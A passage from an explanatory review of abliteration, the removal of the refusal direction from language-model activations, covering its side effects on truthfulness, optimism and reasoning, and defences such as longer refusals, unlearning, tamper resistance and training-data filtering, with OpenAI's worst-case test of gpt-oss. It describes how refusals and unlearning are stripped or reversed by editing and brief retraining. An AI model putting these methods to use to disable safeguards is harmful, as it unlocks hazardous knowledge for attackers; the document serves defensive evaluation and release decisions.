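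Researchers who use an AI judge must still decide what counts as compliance. For harmless requests, Kim and Kim told their judge not to accept partial refusals or overly cautious replies as genuine compliance. The boiler excuse with its remark about trust might fail that test, although Li and colleagues' coders would record it as full compliance. Each definition suits its purpose, since Kim and Kim wanted to know whether a model was irritating to use, and Li and colleagues whether it had done the task.

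Arditi and colleagues' separate safety score avoids the problem with stock phrases, but it doesn't distinguish harmful answers with warnings from those without, so it can't be used to count the answers with warnings either.

The warnings in Liu and colleagues' examples are there in the text of the replies, so misclassification can't be the only explanation for the apparent caution of edited models. Misclassification better explains why two studies of similar models might disagree about how much caution survives.

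### What a warning is evidence of

A model that still gives warnings after the edit may still recognise harm, or it may only have kept a habit of writing cautiously about certain subjects. A single reply won't usually show which. A warning that identifies the specific danger in an unfamiliar request is better evidence of recognition than a sentence about consulting a professional, which a model could attach to almost anything.

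A warning does not make the content next to it safer. Liu and colleagues classified three replies as harmful compliance even though each included a disclaimer about illegality. Someone who wants the harmful part can skip the disclaimer, just as the person avoiding the barbecue can use the boiler excuse and ignore the remark about trust.

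## What else the edit changes

The edit acts on every activation, so if the model also uses the refusal direction for other purposes, the edit disturbs those too. Makers of edited models often advertise the edit as surgical, meaning that it removes refusal and changes nothing else. There is some reason to expect this, because the projection takes little away from the activations of a harmless request.

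### Exam scores and popular misconceptions

Arditi and colleagues gave their 13 models standard tests before and after the edit. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to medicine, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family.

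| Edited model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The knowledge and mathematics scores rose five times and fell five times, mostly by less than a point. The TruthfulQA score fell in all 13 models, by up to 5.9 points in the eight smaller ones. If the edit had no effect on TruthfulQA and the models were independent, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

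Within each family, larger models lost less. Qwen's loss fell from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion weights to 1.4 at 72 billion, so the table understates the loss for the small models that most people run. Losses in mathematics were less predictable. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, while Qwen 14B lost 1.0.

A typical TruthfulQA question is whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Many people would say yes, but no scientific evidence shows that they do. Other questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model may have learned to refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the drop in score. They asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model's response rejected the premise. The edited model's response acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but it also listed reasons why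 a government might hide the truth.

Correcting a question and refusing it both withhold what the user asked for, so the two may share part of a signal. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which retraining a model not to refuse lowered its TruthfulQA score. Retraining involves no projection, so the drop seen after the edit is less likely to be just damage from projection.

### Knowing the true answer and giving it

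A lower score could mean that the edit erased facts or that it changed which answers the model is likely to give. In a 2026 forum post that has not been peer reviewed, an individual researcher tried to separate the two. In a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, a probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 87.3 percent accuracy before the edit and 86.7 percent after it. But the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one on 49.9 percent of TruthfulQA questions before the edit and 46.3 percent after it.

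The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers than on multiple-choice tests. The share of Qwen's answers that contained a falsehood rose from 18.6 to 30.6 percent. In a Llama model it rose from 42.2 to 47.7 percent, and in a Gemma model it hardly changed. The exact rates are uncertain because the researcher edited each model only once and relied on AI judges that did not always agree with human readers. If the pattern holds, multiple-choice tests understate how much the edit increases falsehoods in ordinary use.

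The probe result suggests that most of the information about truth survives, much as recognition of harm does, though possibly in a weakened form.

### How an average can hide the loss

A common way to check an edit is to measure how far it moves the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of each possible output before the edit and q is its probability afterwards. D is zero if nothing changed. The forum post reports a small value, 0.034, for the Qwen model whose written answers had become much less truthful.

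The post gives two reasons why the check could miss this. Ordinary prompts include few questions about popular falsehoods, and when a model is nearly undecided, a small shift in probability can change its answer. Two invented questions, each with one true and one false answer, illustrate the second reason.

| Invented question | Probability of the true answer | Divergence | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
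| Model nearly undecided | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.02 | True → false |
| Model confident | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.18 | True → true |

The change that makes the answer wrong has about one-ninth the divergence of the change that leaves it right. If 10 questions in 100 changed in the first way and the rest stayed the same, accuracy would fall by 10 points, but the average divergence would be only 0.002. The researcher inferred this from the near-even preferences and did not measure divergence on the TruthfulQA questions.

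Arditi and colleagues' data contain a similar contrast. The edit raised Llama-3 8B's average error in predicting ordinary web text by only 0.6 percent, from 2.348 to 2.362, but lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points.

### The edit and its execution

Careless editing may account for some of the benchmark losses in published edited models. In a 2026 forum post, another individual reported tests of an edited 27-billion-weight Qwen model that people had downloaded about 216,000 times. Its MMLU score was 0.66 points below the original's, and its TruthfulQA score was 5.75 points lower under one scoring rule and 6.87 lower under another. These TruthfulQA losses are close to or above the largest that Arditi and colleagues found, even though most of their models were smaller.

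The model's publisher describes the method as a crude proof of concept. Crude execution may explain the size of the loss, but so may differences between this newer model and the older ones. Testing this would require editing the same model both carefully and crudely. Crude execution is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because Arditi and colleagues chose their directions partly to affect responses to harmless requests as little as possible, and TruthfulQA scores still fell.

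The files that come with a model can also introduce errors. Fafuła found that one edited Gemma model came with an outdated template, which garbled the instructions it received. He discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. In an earlier pilot, he had compared an original and an edited model compressed with different software. The edited one no longer seemed to express doubt, but when he compared uncompressed Gemma models, the edited one stated slightly lower confidence than the original. A user who downloads an edited model may therefore see changes unrelated to refusal.

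### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Comparing answers before and after the edit is hard when the original model refuses some questions. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions and predicts a rise in 30 of them, a rate of 50 percent. The edited model gives the same 60 answers and also answers the other 40, predicting a rise in each. Its rate is 70 percent, so it looks more optimistic, even though the edit changed none of the original predictions and only revealed the 40 that the original model withheld.

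Fafuła avoided this problem with a task that no model refused. Each model played the research director of a fund and predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, making five attempts at each prediction for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Two original models and their edited versions made 60 × 18 × 5 × 4 = 21,600 decisions, all from the same fixed reports and debate transcripts. Weekly stock movements are close to random, and no model showed any skill at predicting them, so a consistent difference between two versions would reflect inclination more than ability.

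| Edited minus original | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| 95 percent interval | 8.5 to 16.0 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Fafuła predicted the increase in optimism before collecting the data. The market's rise over the period is unlikely to explain it, because both versions of each model read the same evidence and the edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. Poor instruction-following is also an unlikely cause. Qwen followed the required format equally well before and after the edit, though the edited Gemma was somewhat less specific about what would change its answer.

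Confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose much more in the other family. Gemma's average dropped by less than one hundredth, which is statistically detectable but practically negligible. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16 to 30 percent, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. At the threshold he had fixed in advance, the share barely changed in either family. Despite Gemma's lower confidence, its repeated attempts at a decision agreed about as often as before.

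Fafuła concludes that the edit disturbs decisions unrelated to refusal. The absence of refusals rules out the effect in the 100-question example, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction was inactive during the task. A signal too weak to cause a refusal might still have made the original models more cautious about predicting a rise. He also didn't compare the edited models with versions altered along a random direction, so a different edit of similar size might also have changed their optimism.

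All the decisions came from one task, in Polish, in which the model played a fund manager. The shift might be a general tendency towards agreeable or positive answers, or it might appear only in that role. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure is not fully public. Using one publisher makes the two model families easier to compare, but another publisher's edits might have different effects.

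### Higher costs in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so a refusal can arise at any point in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four such models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Ablation made all four comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 requests that every model had refused, the average compliance score after the edit ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and how the researchers computed the direction. Directions computed before and during the chain of thought were mostly dissimilar, which suggests more than one contributes to refusal.

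The researchers also tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms. For example, a drop from 60 to 54 correct answers in 100 is a 10 percent fall. The worst result among the older chat models, Qwen 7B's 13 percent relative fall on GSM8K, is within the same range, but most of those models lost almost nothing.

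Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that the refusal direction overlaps with what these models use for reasoning. Long chains of thought could also magnify slight damage. A 100-step solution is right about 90 percent of the time if each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, but only about 82 percent of the time if each step is right 99.8 percent of the time. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The tests were also harder than those Arditi and colleagues used, which may account for part of the difference. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so for a model that normally solves 15, one more mistake is a relative loss of 7 percent.

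Under one version of the edit, the share of GPT-OSS 20B's chains of thought that did not finish rose from 2.4 to 39.9 percent, and some looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The other three models rarely failed this way.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report a similar loss of performance in a model derived from GPT-OSS 20B. They work for a company that builds models for soldiers, and wanted the model to answer legitimate questions about weapons and terrorism. Their edit raised the share it answered from 3.0 to 69.5 percent on a set of questions written by US Army veterans. Scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent in relative terms, but scores on general tests fell by 12.3 percent. The loss reached 27.8 percent on graduate-level science questions, while school mathematics showed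 no significant loss. They had tuned the edit extensively, so these losses are hard to attribute to a crude edit.

### Which side effects recur

A lower score on TruthfulQA is the most widespread side effect, appearing in old and new models and after both careful and crude edits. It may not be universal, because the forum post that compared one true answer with one false answer found no significant loss in a Yi model and a Gemma model, each with nine billion weights. Optimism rose in both families that Fafuła tested, but two families are too few to call the effect general. Losses in mathematics and science vary much more, from nothing to more than a quarter of the score. Moral judgement also got worse in Llama 3.1 8B, but not clearly in the two other models that Reblitz-Richardson tested.

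Some side effects are improvements. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether models can report that researchers have inserted a concept into their activations. Ablating the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, even after subtracting false alarms. Each model's largest gain across many combinations of settings was between 14.6 and 58.2 percentage points. At one fixed strength, the average gain ranged from almost nothing to 32.9 points. Ablating a random direction of the same size mostly had no such benefit, so the effect seems specific to refusal. Safety training may teach models to deny having inner states, which would make them less likely to report an inserted concept.

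The same edit may affect models differently partly because the refusal direction overlaps with other concepts' directions more in some models than in others. If a concept's direction has a cosine similarity of c with the refusal direction, the projection leaves √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 99.5 percent for c = 0.1 and 80 percent for c = 0.6. A model should therefore change more if its direction for truthfulness or optimism is close to refusal than if the two are nearly at right angles, although later layers can amplify or repair the damage. Fafuła proposes measuring this overlap for optimism and checking whether it predicts which way each model shifts.

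## Safeguards meant to survive editing

The refusal edit does the least damage when the refusal direction barely overlaps with anything else the model uses. A developer could therefore discourage editing by increasing the overlap, so that removing refusal would also remove abilities the editor wanted to keep. A developer could also accept that refusals can be removed and try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge, either by removing it after training or by keeping it out of the training data.

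These aims need different tests. Testing a safeguard meant to preserve refusal involves checking that the edited model still declines harmful requests, while testing one meant to limit dangerous knowledge involves checking that the model answers dangerous questions badly even when it refuses nothing.

### Longer refusals with reasons

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because refusals are short and similar. Llama-2 7B, for example, repeatedly opens refusals with "I cannot provide". The researchers used another AI model to write longer replies to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these replies and on 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers,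 which were meant to preserve general ability.

They then edited the original and retrained versions of each model and asked each version 550 harmful questions. The table shows the refusal scores and the scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, before and after the edit.

| Model | Refusal score (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100 → 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, longer refusals | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
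| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The extra training lowered each model's MMLU score by about one point. The edit then lowered the scores of two of the three retrained models by about five more points, as one would expect if refusal had become entangled with general ability. The 3B Qwen model does not fit that explanation, because it kept refusing after the edit but lost only half a point, less than its original version did.

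The refusal score can include replies that aren't refusals. An AI judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and the researchers counted every safe reply as a refusal. An edited model that gave the neutral overview and stopped, or that wrote nonsense, could therefore be counted as refusing. About 11 percent of the edited, retrained Llama's replies were incoherent. Even if all of them had counted as refusals, subtracting them would leave a score of about 82 percent, four times the original model's. Nonsense therefore can't explain the result, but harmless overviews might explain part of it. The exact figures also depend on the judge, since a second classifier scored the smallest Qwen model at 89.3 percent instead of 96.7.

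It is also unclear which part of the training helped. The retrained models were trained on thousands more refusals than the originals. A third version, trained on the same number of short refusals, would show whether the length and the reasons matter. In the smallest model, the edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 38 percent in the original and by 13 percent in the retrained version. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that the training spread refusal over several dimensions. But the distance would also shrink less if the edit had removed a direction that mattered less to the retrained model.

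A more basic limit is that the defence protects refusal against only one kind of edit and removes none of the model's knowledge. Retraining can also remove refusals, and the researchers did not test whether the longer refusals withstand it.

### Disguising the refusal signal

A developer can also try to make the refusal direction harder to find without changing the wording of the model's refusals. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts the layers that take them as input, so that the model behaves as it did before. In Llama-3 8B, this raised the refusal score after an edit by only 2.16 points over an undefended model and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point.

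The refusal score rose more in Gemma 2 9B, by 14.70 points, but the model also lost more of its ordinary ability. The defended model still produced harmful output about as often as the undefended one. The additional refusals seem mostly to have replaced replies that were already harmless. A developer who looked only at the refusal score would have overrated the defence.

Researchers are still proposing safeguards of this type, such as *INSEP* (2026), which tries to make the refusal direction inseparable from the rest of the model's activity. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) finds that newer models are not uniformly harder to edit than older ones, so general progress in models has not solved the problem either.

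### Removing knowledge after training

Gradient ascent, a common method of unlearning dangerous knowledge, reverses the usual training signal, adjusting the weights to make a text less probable. Other methods, such as RMU and circuit breaking, disrupt the activations instead. When a hazardous subject comes up, circuit breaking pushes the activations at right angles to their original direction.

All these methods can lower a model's score on questions about the unwanted subject. A low score does not show that the knowledge has gone, because a model can produce it in two ways. Suppose the model's preference for a correct answer is the sum of what supports it minus the sum of what opposes it:

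preference = support − opposition.

| Invented model | Support | Opposition | Preference | Preference after retraining halves the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge erased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge hidden | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Someone who only asks questions can't tell the last two models apart. Unlearning methods mostly measure their progress by the model's output, so nothing in the training favours erasing over hiding. Shankar and colleagues similarly argue that gradient ascent takes a new path rather than retracing the one by which the model learned something, and that this leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

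Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured the two quantities in real models. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation h by the rate at which the probability P of the correct answer changes with that activation:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h.

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of −0.1 contributes −0.2, so it opposes the answer. The researchers used several standard methods to make a small Llama model forget facts about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from. With most of the methods, the neurons' opposition to the answers grew more than their support shrank, which means the models had largely learned to suppress the answers.

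The later layers of one unlearned model gave another sign of this. They favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one only about 20 percent of the time, whereas a model that had never learned the fact would do so about half the time. For the rate to be that far below chance, the model must still carry information about which answer is right. Rupa and Andy's probe similarly revealed memorised texts by misclassifying all of them.

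### When forgotten facts return

If the knowledge is only hidden, retraining on some of the forgotten facts should bring back others. Yang and colleagues tested this with three-choice questions. They used only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model started with zero accuracy.

After retraining on a small part of the facts it had unlearned, the Llama model correctly answered between 18 and 68 percent of questions about the rest, depending on the unlearning method. Guessing would give 33 percent. With four of the six standard methods, the model scored well above chance. The retraining had not included the facts tested, so the model must have kept them through the unlearning.

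The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities. They report that this also brought back forgotten knowledge, but their figures support this claim less well. The test contained only questions that the model had got wrong, so any disturbance that made it guess again would raise its score from zero towards 33 percent. Across two models and six standard methods, only one of the 12 scores was clearly higher than that, at 64 percent for gradient ascent in a Qwen model.

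*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that harmless retraining can undo unlearning. The researchers used circuit breaking on a model with almost seven billion weights to suppress biological knowledge that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons. The method did little harm to general ability and withstood hostile prompts about as well as the best alternative tested. But retraining the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the suppressed subject quickly undid the protection.

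Yang and colleagues encouraged erasure directly by adding a penalty for any growth in opposition, so the method had to work mainly by reducing support. After retraining on some of the forgotten facts, the Llama model answered only 15 percent of the others. Its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep fell from 89.2 percent before unlearning to 84.7 percent, and its average on general tests fell by about one point.

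The same method did less well in a second experiment, which used invented authors. A score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 18 to 32 after retraining, compared with 44 to 88 for the standard methods, so some knowledge had survived. Both experiments concern isolated facts, such as a person's nationality. Practical knowledge about a hazardous subject consists of many connected facts and may be harder to remove.

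Ablating the refusal direction does not necessarily restore unlearned knowledge, so unlearning adds a second obstacle for someone who has edited a model, though it is often easy to overcome.

### An early attempt at tamper resistance

By 2024, researchers knew that retraining could undo most safeguards, and some tried to train models to withstand it. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method that simulates attempts to retrain a model, then trains the model to keep its safeguard despite them.

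According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups later tested the method and found that it resisted retraining poorly, made models less fluent and damaged abilities it was not meant to affect. O'Brien's team left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

The same gap between first reports and later tests appears across the field. Casper and colleagues write that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences last only around several hundred steps of retraining, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens. (One step usually processes several examples, so these figures are not directly comparable.) The gap may be partly because developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, while outside testers can try others.

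In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite studies that reversed unlearning with even fewer examples, under 100. They describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens apiece. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others, identical in design, on collections without documents about the biology that stood in for weapons knowledge.

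The filter first looked for technical terms from a list of about 6,000, and passed more than 90 percent of documents without further checks. A small language model then read the rest and decided which ones to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the language model and discarded everything the word list had caught, which was 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Every version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

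| Model | Hazard-related biology, multiple choice (%) | Hazard-related biology, options not shown (%) | Average on general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Filter with a second check in the last training stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the biology questions. The filtered models scored at or barely above that level when they could not compare the options, but about ten points above it on the multiple-choice version. The filter may have missed some relevant text, and the questions may also contain clues to their answers. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test. The researchers removed the questions that other models could guess, but some clues may remain.

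None of these models had learned to refuse, because the researchers gave them no chat training. Their scores were therefore already measured without refusals, so a refusal edit would uncover nothing more.

The protection from filtering also lasted longer than the safeguards added after training. When retrained on the kind of text that the filter had removed, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. Retraining on unrelated text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

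Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and text about actual weapons would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how good the text must be, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the shortage would stop anyone.

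The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about the subject to the training data. This did not help overall and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded biological taught the models to exploit clues in the questions.

### When the user supplies the missing text

Filtering removed facts from the models but not their ability to find and use facts in a text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer with a particular scientific abstract but not without it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model.

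Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped models from answering even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But none of the combinations worked once the researchers also retrained the models.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model helps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can find it too, so the model gives them little extra help. Their test also used the easiest case, where one short abstract contained the whole answer. A real project might require finding many papers, judging which are reliable and noticing what they leave out. Human experts search better than novices, so a model with no background in a subject may also do worse at such work. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this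 in large models.

### Facts can be filtered, habits less so

Filtering training data works for biology but has not produced robust refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. In earlier studies, some filtered models were easier to manipulate with prompts.

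They suggest that filtering training data works better on knowledge than on propensities. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request needs no special facts, so a model can pick up either from ordinary conversation, and a little retraining can bring it out. This would also explain why developers can't protect refusal by filtering out examples of compliance, since helpful answers teach compliance too.

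The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction, between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours. But Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering failed for niche scientific topics, even though these consist of precise facts, and an attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss models that had little effect. A narrow topic may be too easy to reconstruct from surrounding knowledge. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can work in computer security, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

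A similar approach has worked in models that process proteins instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because they might have filled the gap from related data.

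Several reviews rank filtering training data among the most durable safeguards for open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it is more than ten times as resistant as training done afterwards. Tse and colleagues judge it similarly but advise against relying on it alone. These reviews are not fully independent, because the tenfold figure comes from the biology experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, and one of that study's two lead researchers also helped write two of the other reviews discussed here.

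### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

Casper and colleagues suggested that the effects of unlearning might last longer if developers applied it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them.

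To measure durability, they retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens, for their smallest and largest models.

| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
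| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

With suppression during pretraining, the smallest model required three times as much text and the largest required 20 times as much. Unlearning after pretraining added little to filtering at any model size. Glarou and Jaggi used the same amount of medical text for suppression and unlearning, so the difference must come from the timing and the method.

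General ability fell only slightly. The largest model's error in predicting ordinary text was 0.01 higher than an unfiltered model's. Ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

The suppressed model does not meet the usual definition of unlearning, which requires a model to behave as if it had never seen the data. The model trained with filtering alone never saw the medical documents, and the suppressed model did much worse than that one on medical questions. Someone retraining the suppressed model would first have to undo this damage.

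Two million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining text. Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens here, while the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues withstood about 300 million. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough medicine to pass a test. When Glarou and Jaggi tested with medical questions instead, the suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one after a longer retraining run, but no longer scored lower than the model with individual tokens filtered out. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model with more than about one billion weights or on knowledge that is actually dangerous.

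### What remains once refusals are gone

Suppose someone has removed a model's refusals completely, by whatever means. What the model can still reveal depends on which safeguard its developer chose.

| Safeguard | What is left in the model | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer refusals with reasons | All the dangerous knowledge it had | Protects refusal against one kind of edit |
| Disguised refusal signal | All the dangerous knowledge it had | In one of two models, more refusals but about as much harmful output |
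| Unlearning after training | Often much of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Brief retraining can restore it, sometimes even on harmless text |
| Tamper-resistance training | Often much of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Lasts around several hundred steps in outside tests |
| Filtering the training data | Little of the filtered knowledge, but the ability to use text that a user supplies | Works for broad subjects, less well for narrow topics and habits |
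| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Less of the target knowledge than filtering alone leaves | Tested only on medicine, in models of up to about one billion weights |

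## What this means for decisions to release weights

A refusal rate describes a model as its developer trained it. Once the weights are public, anyone can edit the refusals away, and the rate no longer applies to the edited copy. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore also needs to know what the model can do when it refuses nothing.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose two developers test their new models on dangerous requests, and each model refuses 98 percent of them. Each developer then removes the refusals from a private copy and gives that copy a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, with four options per question. Model A scores 70 percent and model B scores 26 percent, while guessing would score about 25 percent.

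These scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

| Invented model | Dangerous requests refused | Score with refusals removed | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 98% | 26% | about 1% |

Model B's extra point is probably luck. On a test of 400 questions, a model that only guessed would typically score within about two points of 25 percent.

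Once edited, models A and B both answer willingly, but model A gives knowledgeable answers and model B's are mostly wrong. Anyone who looked only at refusals would treat the two models alike.

Model B's low score may not last. Brief retraining can restore unlearned knowledge, and even a model trained on filtered data can use text that someone supplies. The developer should therefore repeat the test after retraining and with web access.

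Editing a model's activations to remove refusals can also lower its scores on science questions, as it did for FitzGerald and colleagues. A developer who tested a copy damaged in this way would underestimate what an attacker could get from the weights with a method that does less damage.

Model A's score could overstate the danger. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and knowing what a laboratory procedure requires is different from being able to carry it out. Much of the information in model A's answers may also be in any university library. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether the model would help people do something they could not otherwise do.

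### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer some of these questions before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI instead tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. Removing a model's refusals and pushing its abilities as far as possible in order to test it is called worst-case evaluation.

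The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first retrained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities, as measured by tests. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in a single field, including one that used web searches for biology and another that practised hacking on security competition problems.

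For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its own closed model o3 that does not refuse. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

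Refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is. On a test of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts, which was about 20 percent.

On the four main biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison. But when gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor web search, another open model performed at or near its level on most of the tests.

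Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal anything new. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them at least once. Someone searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

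OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates that addition. The researchers did not retrain the other models, so those models' scores probably understate their worst cases. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is less secure, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody restored the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

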